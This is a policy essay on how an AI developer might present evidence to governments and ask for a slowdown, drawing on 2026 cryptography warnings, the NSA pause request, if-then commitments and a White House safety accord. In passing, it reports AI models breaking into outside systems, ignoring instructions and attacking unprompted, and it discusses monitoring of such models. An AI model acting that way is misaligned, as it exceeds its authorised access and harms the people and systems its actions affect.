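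Good research can therefore change what politicians do. But only about one additional municipality in ten acted, even though the researchers had nothing to sell and the letters were cheap, uncontroversial and likely to bring in money. A slowdown would be expensive and would face powerful opponents, so a briefing about it would probably persuade a smaller share of officials to act.

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023) and found two biases. Policymakers changed their minds more when a program did better than they had expected than when it did worse, and they paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. A warning is bad news for an official who hopes AI will bring growth or military strength, so the official may underreact to it. Neglecting uncertainty could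 either strengthen or weaken a warning's effect. An official who hears METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration may forget how wide its range was, and then feel misled if a later estimate is lower.

Stronger evidence does not reliably produce action either. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to how they communicated with residents. The cities later adopted the changes in 27% of cases. The size and statistical strength of the results hardly predicted which changes they adopted. Cities were much more likely to adopt a change to a letter they already sent than one that required a new letter.

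Elected officials also have to consider voters, many of whom distrust AI companies. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so unfamiliarity with AI doesn't fully explain the distrust. Gallup and Bentley University found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly in 2025, up from 21% in 2023. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. Curi cites a more recent poll in which a majority of Americans considered AI bad for society.

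This does not necessarily hurt the case for a slowdown. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, told Curi that his party should make an issue of the AI industry's political money and its data centers. A politician like him might vote to slow the companies down while attacking the one that asked for it. A developer that wants the slowdown more than it wants credit should be prepared to accept the attack.

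## Briefing officials: whom to tell, and how much in secret

After having its evidence checked, a developer must still decide which officials to tell first, whether to bring in rival companies, and what to keep secret. In 2026 several companies faced these choices when their models became unexpectedly good at finding weaknesses in encryption. They warned the American government privately, and it asked them to pause that research.

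### The cryptography warnings of 2026

The encryption that protects websites, bank logins and messages relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published new "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. Most organizations were replacing their old encryption slowly because nobody had yet built such a computer, but AI made replacing it more urgent.

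The first results were made public on July 28, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both attacks at little risk.

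The findings that alarmed the government concerned encryption already in use, and the companies reported them privately. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google briefed the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. The companies said they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

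| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | Private talks begin |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold, according to Reuters |
| November | Google's research comes to a standstill, according to Reuters, and an OpenAI executive tells staff to stop using AI on problems that could break encryption |
| December 2 | The NSA and two other agencies warn the public |
| December 3 | The New York Times reports the request to pause |
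| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement |
| December 7 | Reuters reports that the NSA is weighing wider restrictions |

The public warning had two parts that were hard to reconcile. The NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight large technology companies backed the call. A cryptographer told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was quite rare (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

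Three days later Anthropic (2026) published its joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly reported them. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They would also finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

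Accounts differ on which companies paused. A Reuters report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the New York Times reported a request only to OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with it. The joint statement announced no pause, but the companies promised safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks.

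These accounts could all be true if most of the work stopped while a few people continued under NSA oversight, but outsiders cannot tell whether that happened. On November 30, more than a month into its reported hold, Anthropic published four papers on a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards, though it may have finished them before the hold began.

The restrictions under discussion would go further than a pause. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users could do, and a requirement that the agency see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

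### Why the government acted

The companies made a narrow claim that mathematicians could settle. A post on the Cryptography Engineering blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that some such claims are much easier to check than others. The attack on HAWK ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could confirm that it recovered the secret keys. The AES result only made an attack somewhat faster, which is harder to confirm. Even a computer-checked proof of such a speedup needs human experts to confirm that the theorem matches what its authors meant to prove.

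If nobody had yet broken the encryption in use, the private findings were probably closer to the AES kind. Few officials anywhere could have judged them, but those at the NSA could. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an encryption emergency. According to The New York Times, the agency had also spent months running its own AI-driven tests of encryption standards, so it may have had results to compare with the private findings.

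The government was also at risk. The NSA's advisory, reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt once they can. A secret sent in 2026 may still matter in 2036, so it was already too late to protect some messages by switching to post-quantum encryption. Officials who might have debated harm to the public for years had an immediate reason to protect their own communications.

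The new standards that would fix the problem already existed, and the government already wanted everyone to adopt them. The companies made only the uncontroversial request that this happen sooner. The pause was the government's idea. It covered one subject, from which the companies probably earned very little, and left them free to keep training general models.

Several companies reported similar progress, which made the claim harder to dismiss as one firm's advertising. Because these features all occurred together, it is impossible to say which mattered most. But the NSA's ability to check the claim was probably indispensable, because otherwise the administration would have had to take the companies' word about mathematics that almost nobody could follow.

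### Why a general slowdown is a different request

No mathematician can prove that AI as a whole is advancing too fast. Even METR's measurement of the speed-up from inside one company produced a wide range of estimates. Governments also have no safer substitute for frontier AI that they could tell everyone to adopt. Sam Altman said on a podcast on December 6 that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research, but he called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it.

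The government has shown no sign of giving up the capability. It asked private companies to stop while its own code-breaking agency kept testing encryption with AI and considered demanding to see the companies' findings first. This is closer to Roosevelt and Churchill keeping the bomb secret than to biologists postponing their experiments. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that the government's approach amounted to nationalizing the research and that foreign companies would continue the work that Americans could not do. Here too, evidence of a capability seems to have made officials want to control it themselves.

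The episode does give the developer one useful argument, that narrow restrictions may expire too soon. Models become better at cryptography largely because they become better at mathematics in general, and the request did not cover general progress. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were 90 days behind American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to need until mid-2027 to move their own systems to new encryption, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. If the 90-day figure is roughly right, a pause confined to American companies will stop protecting most organizations long before they have changed their encryption. Officials who see this problem in cryptography may be more willing to consider whether other narrow restrictions share it.

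The best-known critic of slowing the research is Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and supports careful disclosure where defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that new mathematics will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but Reuters' sources said the pause had frustrated other cryptographers too.

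Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement, which is odd for two companies that had reportedly paused. Citing it may have been the closest they could come to objecting in public.

Goldwasser is right that finding a weakness early helps whenever defenders can repair it in time. When the repair takes years, spies could steal a written description of the weakness, and a short delay may be worthwhile. Her distinction is useful beyond cryptography, because under the proposed pause a developer would keep testing its existing models and stop only the training of more capable ones. That preserves much of the research she wants to protect, but it doesn't address her other point, that rivals abroad may make the same discoveries anyway.

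### The April briefings on Mythos Preview

Officials had already responded to a broader warning in the spring. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company withheld the model from the public but gave access to a group of firms and other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix the flaws first. It also said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials.

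That week the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in the heads of large banks to make sure they understood the risk. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model was the first to get all the way through its small, weakly defended practice network. These reactions were quick and sensible, and all concerned defense. They came only weeks after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, so American officials could use a warning from a company that another part of their government was fighting.

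The difference from the autumn lies partly in what officials still had to do. Anthropic had restricted the dangerous model before the announcement, and the repairs were up to the owners of the software. With cryptography, the dangerous work was still going on inside the companies, and only they could stop it. A developer that wants officials to act should therefore tell them plainly which part of the danger it cannot handle alone. If it announces that it has taken every precaution, officials may reasonably conclude that they don't need to act.

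Broader public warnings followed. In June, intelligence agencies in the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told leaders to expect AI-enabled attacks within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They named no company. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic joined Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in an open letter with much the same message, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). With so many signatories, the letter was bound to be general. It called for "collective action" to strengthen defenses, which many organizations may have needed to hear, but it gave no particular official a claim to check or a decision to make.

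### Whom to tell first

A developer should usually start with the agency that can check its claim. Anyone more senior will ask that agency whether the claim is true, and briefing them goes much better if the agency's experts already have an answer, as Bohr's meeting with an unprepared Churchill showed.

The right agency to brief depends on the evidence. For a weakness in encryption, it was clearly the NSA. For a model that attacks strangers unprompted, CAISI or the AI Security Institute would be more suitable, because both already test models and neither would gain much from one that disobeys. Officials assessing biological evidence need to know how hard the laboratory work is.

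An intelligence service may want to classify what a developer shows it. The NSA breaks codes as well as making them, so it could use a new way to attack encryption. One of Reuters' sources said that some cryptographers who are not American could find themselves barred from their own results. A developer barred from its results would lose the evidence it needed to persuade everyone else, including legislators and allies. Before the first briefing, it should write a summary containing nothing that needs protection, give copies to its independent evaluator, and try to agree in writing on who else may hear what. In the cryptography case, the companies wisely briefed CAISI, a civilian office that doesn't break codes, as well as the NSA.

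The president's staff should hear next, within days. They can get several agencies to act together, and they resent learning of a problem late, as Anthropic found in the autumn of 2026 after its models' incidents on government websites. Anthropic was apparently sharing its cryptography findings promptly during the same months, so officials saw it be much more candid about one subject than the other. In December, Jay Clayton connected the White House with the intelligence agencies, as the Director of National Intelligence who also leads the president's task force on AI. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly contributed to the choice of Clayton.

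A developer should brief the legislature as well as the executive branch, even though legislatures are slow and their members talk to reporters. VandeHei's account of the private talks mentions only the executive branch. That may be enough for a voluntary pause in one kind of research, but a lasting limit on private companies will probably need a law, and members who first hear of the evidence when someone asks for their votes have good reason to be suspicious. In the United States, the intelligence committees of both houses can receive classified briefings. A developer should ask to brief the leading members of both parties together, before it makes any public appeal, so that neither party comes to associate the warning with the other.

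Allied governments can supply a second opinion, but only if they see the evidence for themselves. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He called the discovery new and valid, and told them to ask the NSA who had made it. His confirmation is useful, but if the British experts examined only what Washington sent them, the two governments' agreement is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would be. The same was true of the American and British reviews of the atomic bomb in 1941. Britain's AI Security Institute can test many frontier models directly, so a developer can often let an ally reach its own conclusion,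 though it could hardly do so with a flaw in American military encryption.

### Alone or with rivals

The joint statement of December 5 was more persuasive because the two companies had found the weaknesses separately. The earlier worked example gives an idea of how much this can add. There, a plain warning from one company raised an official's belief in a serious danger from 20% to 32%. If a second company gave the same warning independently, the belief would rise to

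(0.2 × 0.85²) / (0.2 × 0.85² + 0.8 × 0.45²) ≈ 47%,

and a third would take it to about 63%. If the companies had agreed on a common message first, the second and third would add almost nothing.

Real companies fall somewhere in between. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI never spoke to each other, both might gain from the same rules, so an official has reason to discount their agreement. The figures of 47% and 63% are therefore close to the most that extra warnings could achieve in this example.

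Companies should present their evidence separately and make their request together. An official who has heard three accounts, with different tests and perhaps some disagreements, can judge whether they support one another. The official also needs to know whether all three companies would accept the same limit. A joint request about the pace of AI invites David Sacks's accusation that the companies want to form a cartel, so they should make it to the government, with lawyers present, and avoid settling terms among themselves beforehand. A developer that cannot persuade any rival to join should still brief officials alone, because waiting for the others uses up its lead.

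### How much to keep secret

Secrecy helped the cryptography companies at first. They could show the NSA work that would have been reckless to publish, and officials could ask basic questions and change their minds in private. The secret held for months, but the public warning still came sooner than the companies had expected.

The warning then caused a good deal of confusion (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell below $52,000. Anthropic had published its theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards two days before the agencies told everyone to adopt them, so many readers wrongly assumed that the two events were connected. Goldwasser says the attack would need astronomical quantum computing resources to threaten any deployed system.

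People with partial knowledge made it harder to tell what had happened. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of the web. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and could not give all the details, but he told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was affected. Both statements could be true, since a weakness may fall well short of a break, but readers could not tell whether they were. Attackers also learned roughly where to look, and even knowing that a weakness exists helps someone decide which problem to give a powerful model.

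A vague public warning can thus reveal something to attackers without giving critics anything to test. The public also could not tell whose judgment it was hearing, because Anthropic and OpenAI had consulted the government on what to disclose, the White House promoted their statement, and the companies' reassurance closely matched the agencies'. That reassurance may well be correct, but a skeptic in Congress has no way to check it. The same would be true if a company and an agency agreed in private that a danger was grave.

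Some techniques let a company prove part of a claim without revealing the dangerous part. If a company can break an encryption method, an official can send it a newly encrypted message and check the answer without learning how the company decrypted it. Goldwasser helped invent a much more general version of this idea, the zero-knowledge proof, in the 1980s. Sending a test message works only for a complete attack, so it would not have helped with weaknesses that nobody had yet turned into a working attack. For the flaws that Mythos Preview found, Anthropic published digital fingerprints of its unreleased reports. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a report's contents, but once the flaw is repaired and the report is public, anyone can check that the company had written the report by the time it published the fingerprint.

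Where no such technique applies, the developer can give different people different amounts of detail. The few experts who check the claim need the method. Senior officials and the legislators on the relevant committees need the result, how the experts checked it, how wrong it might be and who disagreed. The public can hear how serious the danger is, what to do about it and which body confirmed it. Whitehouse's brief statement that the discovery was new and valid is a good model for telling the public, because he put his agency's reputation behind the claim and told attackers almost nothing. The NCSC also reminded organizations of its existing deadlines, which gave them something definite to do.

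Much of the evidence for a wider slowdown does not need to be kept secret. A description of how an attack works can help an attacker, but reporting that a model ignored its instructions in 12 of 100 trials carries very little risk. The same is true of publishing most figures on how fast a company's models are improving, but revealing the methods behind the improvement could help competitors go faster. A developer that wants governments to restrain the whole industry should publish nearly all of its evidence about misconduct and pace, and agree with officials on a date for reviewing whatever remains secret. Otherwise the people who would have to vote for a slowdown, or live under it, will have to rely on the word of a company and an intelligence agency, even though many of them trust neither.

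## Choosing what to ask governments for

An official who believes a developer's evidence still needs to know what the developer wants the government to do. In the cryptography case, the government decided this itself and asked for a halt only to one line of research, not to general training. A wider slowdown needs a broader measure, and the possible measures differ greatly in how much AI development they would slow.

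| Request | What it would slow | Whom it binds | What officials need to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt to one line of research | That subject only | Companies working on it | The work creates a specific danger |
| Required outside testing | Very little, unless a bad result has consequences | Developers of the most capable models | Models may have dangerous skills or tendencies |
| Power to block a training run | Particular models | Any company whose plans an agency judges too risky | The next model would be dangerous, or its safeguards are too weak |
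| A waiting period between model generations | The use of AI to build better AI | Companies at or near the frontier | AI is speeding up AI research |
| A limit on computing power | Large training runs or experiments | Anyone with enough chips | More computing power is what makes models dangerous |
| Permission for companies to coordinate | Nothing by itself | Only companies that agree | Companies would slow down if the law let them |

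### How much each measure would slow

Testing delays a model only while the tests run, and the company may carry on after a bad result unless another rule forbids it. A power to block training is much stronger, but an agency using it would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, based on the company's previous model, forecasts of the next one and the state of the safeguards.

Officials could also misuse such a power to punish a company they dislike. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's view that the government should be able to block internal training as well as commercial releases, but only through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secretive decisions. Anthropic has reason to care about the process. The Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk, and in June 2026, according to the Center for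 American Progress, a think tank, the administration used export controls to force the company to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from the public.

A waiting period would bar a company from using a new model to help build its successors until some weeks had passed. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress accelerates. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model they have, which is only slightly behind.

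Suppose, for illustration, that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so the wait delays them by 20 days. Over six generations, the delay adds up to 120 days. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. To gain even one year on these assumptions, each wait would have to be about 180 days. The measure does cause more delay as self-improvement gets faster, which is a point in its favor. If each model doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay researchers by 30 days per generation instead of 20.

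A limit on computing power has the opposite weakness, because it allows more capable models as methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. A model that needs ten times the legal limit today would then fit under it in about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3), or about one year if AI doubled the pace of those improvements. An official could also point out that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Limiting the compute that companies use for research experiments would fit that evidence better, since experiments produce better methods, but inspectors would find such a limit harder to check.

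### If-then commitments

Many of these requests are easier to accept if they depend on something that has not happened yet. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a model with a certain dangerous capability must have certain protections in place, and the developer delays its work if they are not ready. In one of his examples, the capability is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is ensuring that users cannot easily get that help.

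This lets people agree on a rule while disagreeing about the future. An official who thinks the capability is decades away gives up very little by accepting the rule, and someone who expects it next year gets a rule in time. A paused developer can use the same idea when it briefs a government, by asking officials before an evaluator runs a test what result would justify a waiting period or a block on training. Officials who have written down their answer will find it harder to explain away that result later. The developer, in turn, has to drop the request if the result is reassuring.

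The rule for uncertain cases is the hardest part to write. For months, Anthropic could not tell whether its model's biological risks were high or low. A rule that applied only once somebody had proved the danger would have done nothing during that time, while a rule that applied until the company had proved its model safe would have taken effect at once. If companies remain this uncertain for years, as Karnofsky expects, the burden of proof will matter more than the exact capability named in the rule.

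Someone other than the developer must also decide whether the condition has been met. Anthropic's first scaling policy was an if-then commitment, and the company itself judged whether the condition had been met. Its staff came under pressure to find that it had not.

### Pausing together, and the antitrust problem

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett extended the conditional idea to several companies in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They study the capability, add protections, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

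Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to get AI companies to pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, or all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if it found a dangerous model at any of them. The law could also require them to pause.

The voluntary versions work only if each company would rather pause together than race ahead alone. Suppose a company assigns a value of 4 to a joint pause, 3 to racing while its rival pauses, 2 to a race between the two, and 0 to pausing alone. If it believes the rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so it should pause when *p* is above two thirds. An open conversation with the rival might well raise *p* above that threshold. But if racing while the rival pauses is worth 5 instead of 3, pausing is never the better choice, however much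 the company trusts its rival, and only a rule with penalties will stop it from racing.

Officials cannot tell which of these situations a company is in. A company that says it would slow down if others did is claiming to be in the first, and a government can easily test that claim by giving permission. If the companies then carry on at full speed, officials will have reason to doubt the claim.

Companies need permission because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to produce less is one of the clearest violations, and a good motive is a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though it argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Amodei wrote in his September essay that some forms of coordination on pace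 are "legally challenging" and will require government support.

There are several ways to address the antitrust risk of a joint pause. Competitors may lobby together for a law, because the courts protect joint petitions to the government. They can ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though the letter does not stop customers or state governments from suing. The Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defense against antitrust claims. Congress could also pass a narrow exemption, as it did in 2006 for companies cooperating on medicines against pandemics and biological attacks. A legal duty to pause avoids the problem entirely, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another.

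A narrow antitrust exemption would partly answer David Sacks's warning about a cartel. It could cover only agreements to delay training or research, exclude discussion of prices, customers or wages, and end when an independent evaluator reports that the danger has passed. It would not satisfy someone who thinks the delay itself is anticompetitive.

### What companies and their staff asked for in 2026

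The requests grew more specific over four months. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They wanted the government to make sure that a slowdown would be possible later. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) emphasizes that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

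The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatures. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count from the first evening, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

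Mowshowitz thinks the modest wording was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for many years, thought the letter understated the danger. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball of OpenAI says that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

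The letter's vagueness probably helped it collect signatures, but it also meant that no particular official had a decision to make. Paul Berg and his colleagues were just as uncertain about recombinant DNA in 1974, but they asked the NIH to set up a committee, and it soon did.

Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He specified that pacing does not mean halting training. He said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so extra time is now much more useful.

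In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) recalls that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the plan within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed, and Washington then called it a hoax.

The November 30 essay turned part of this plan into an outline for legislation, with five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
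2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit, perhaps a waiting period, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. A further rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

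Amodei again rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. His fifth principle could still stop a lot of work. In a follow-up post, Parekh (2026) explains that in September Amodei had considered either limiting the compute used for capabilities research or blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety and security. He now prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh describes this rule, combined with the power to block training, as close to a license to train, and thinks the combination received too little attention.

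Hours later, OpenAI's leaders published their own essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only after proving their safeguards work. This is another if-then commitment, but Parekh points out that the essay gives the government no role and offers no way to enforce the limits. An official who hears both companies ask for limits might therefore think they agree on more than they do.

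### What the government agreed to

The administration's main answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to also check the monitoring, and have an independent committee of its board oversee everything.

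The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

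*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. This fits his view that lawsuits and customers discipline companies enough. Amodei also signed the voluntary accord, but called it only "a start". He thinks a single defecting company could put the public at risk, which the accord cannot prevent.

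The White House set up a task force to carry out the accord, and the task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3, its chairs and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, which *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) still called nonbinding. The companies are to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Control standards and board reviews have deadlines in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

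| What companies or their staff asked for | What they had by early December |
|---|---|
| An international effort to build tools for pacing | A hotline with China for reporting incidents |
| Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | A promise by six companies to hire outside auditors |
| Required testing, with power to block training | Voluntary controls |
| A waiting period and limits on the pace of progress | Nothing |
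| Government support for coordination | Regular meetings on safety standards |

The auditors are the closest the accord comes to a success. Amodei thinks the accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed, but an auditor that a company chooses and pays may have much less access than he had in mind, and less reason to report bad news. The meetings on standards could also be useful if the companies ever want to discuss the pace of development, though a voluntary accord does not change antitrust law.

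It is unclear how much the companies' requests contributed to the accord. It came 17 days after Amodei's September essay, but it also followed a series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems, and one of its provisions is that models should not do so. The government responded to evidence of misconduct by asking for better supervision. It did not accept that progress was too fast, and Basu summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

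The November proposals were days old when the task force met, and nobody in the administration can enact most of them alone. Their prospects depend more on Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said the party was working on comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

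### Writing a request that officials can use

A developer should ask for a measure that follows from its evidence, since officials tend to respond to what the evidence directly shows. A test that shows hacking skill supports required testing and tighter access. Repeated misconduct that persists despite attempts to fix it supports giving officials the power to block the next training run. For a waiting period, officials need evidence that AI is doing the research. METR's assessment is the best available evidence of this, and Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* reports a more concrete example from Anthropic. Models working on an open problem in AI safety improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. The same article acknowledges that such results don't show when AI research will become fully automatic. They are a reason to lengthen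 the wait if the speed-up in research grows, and to shorten it if the speed-up proves smaller than METR estimated.

A developer should also accept limits at least as strict as those it wants for its rivals. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November, as well as making recommendations, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. But it recommended that everyone wait 60 to 90 days and adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Amodei could fairly reply that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might lose its lead if it waited 90 days alone. A company that is pausing anyway loses little by adopting the longer wait immediately. One that is still training could promise in writing to adopt it on the day its main rivals do.

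Which companies a waiting period binds depends on how lawmakers define it. Amodei would apply it to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so lawmakers would have to choose a baseline. If they compare a new model with the best in the industry, the leader has to wait while its rivals catch up freely. If they compare it with the same company's previous model, everyone waits and the leader keeps its position. A leader that asked for the industry-wide comparison would be giving up an advantage, so officials worried about regulatory capture would have less reason to object.

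Every measure should also have an end date or a review. Officials who doubt the danger can accept a temporary rule more easily, and it fits what many signers of the July letter say they want. But if the only condition is a fixed date, companies may save up their ideas and use them all the next day. It would be better for the rule to expire after, say, a year unless an independent evaluator reports that specified faults remain, and to allow it to end sooner if those faults are gone. These terms should be written down in advance, since flu researchers announced a 60-day pause that lasted a year.

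A developer should have the legal text ready before it shows anyone its evidence. For years Anthropic and other safety advocates asked mostly for transparency and for measures that kept options open. Amodei explained in June that it had been hard to persuade most policymakers of anything more, and hard to design good rules before the effects of AI were visible. That month Anthropic published a fuller framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called transparency alone insufficient. By July there was also a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction, and a drafter could start from that definition.

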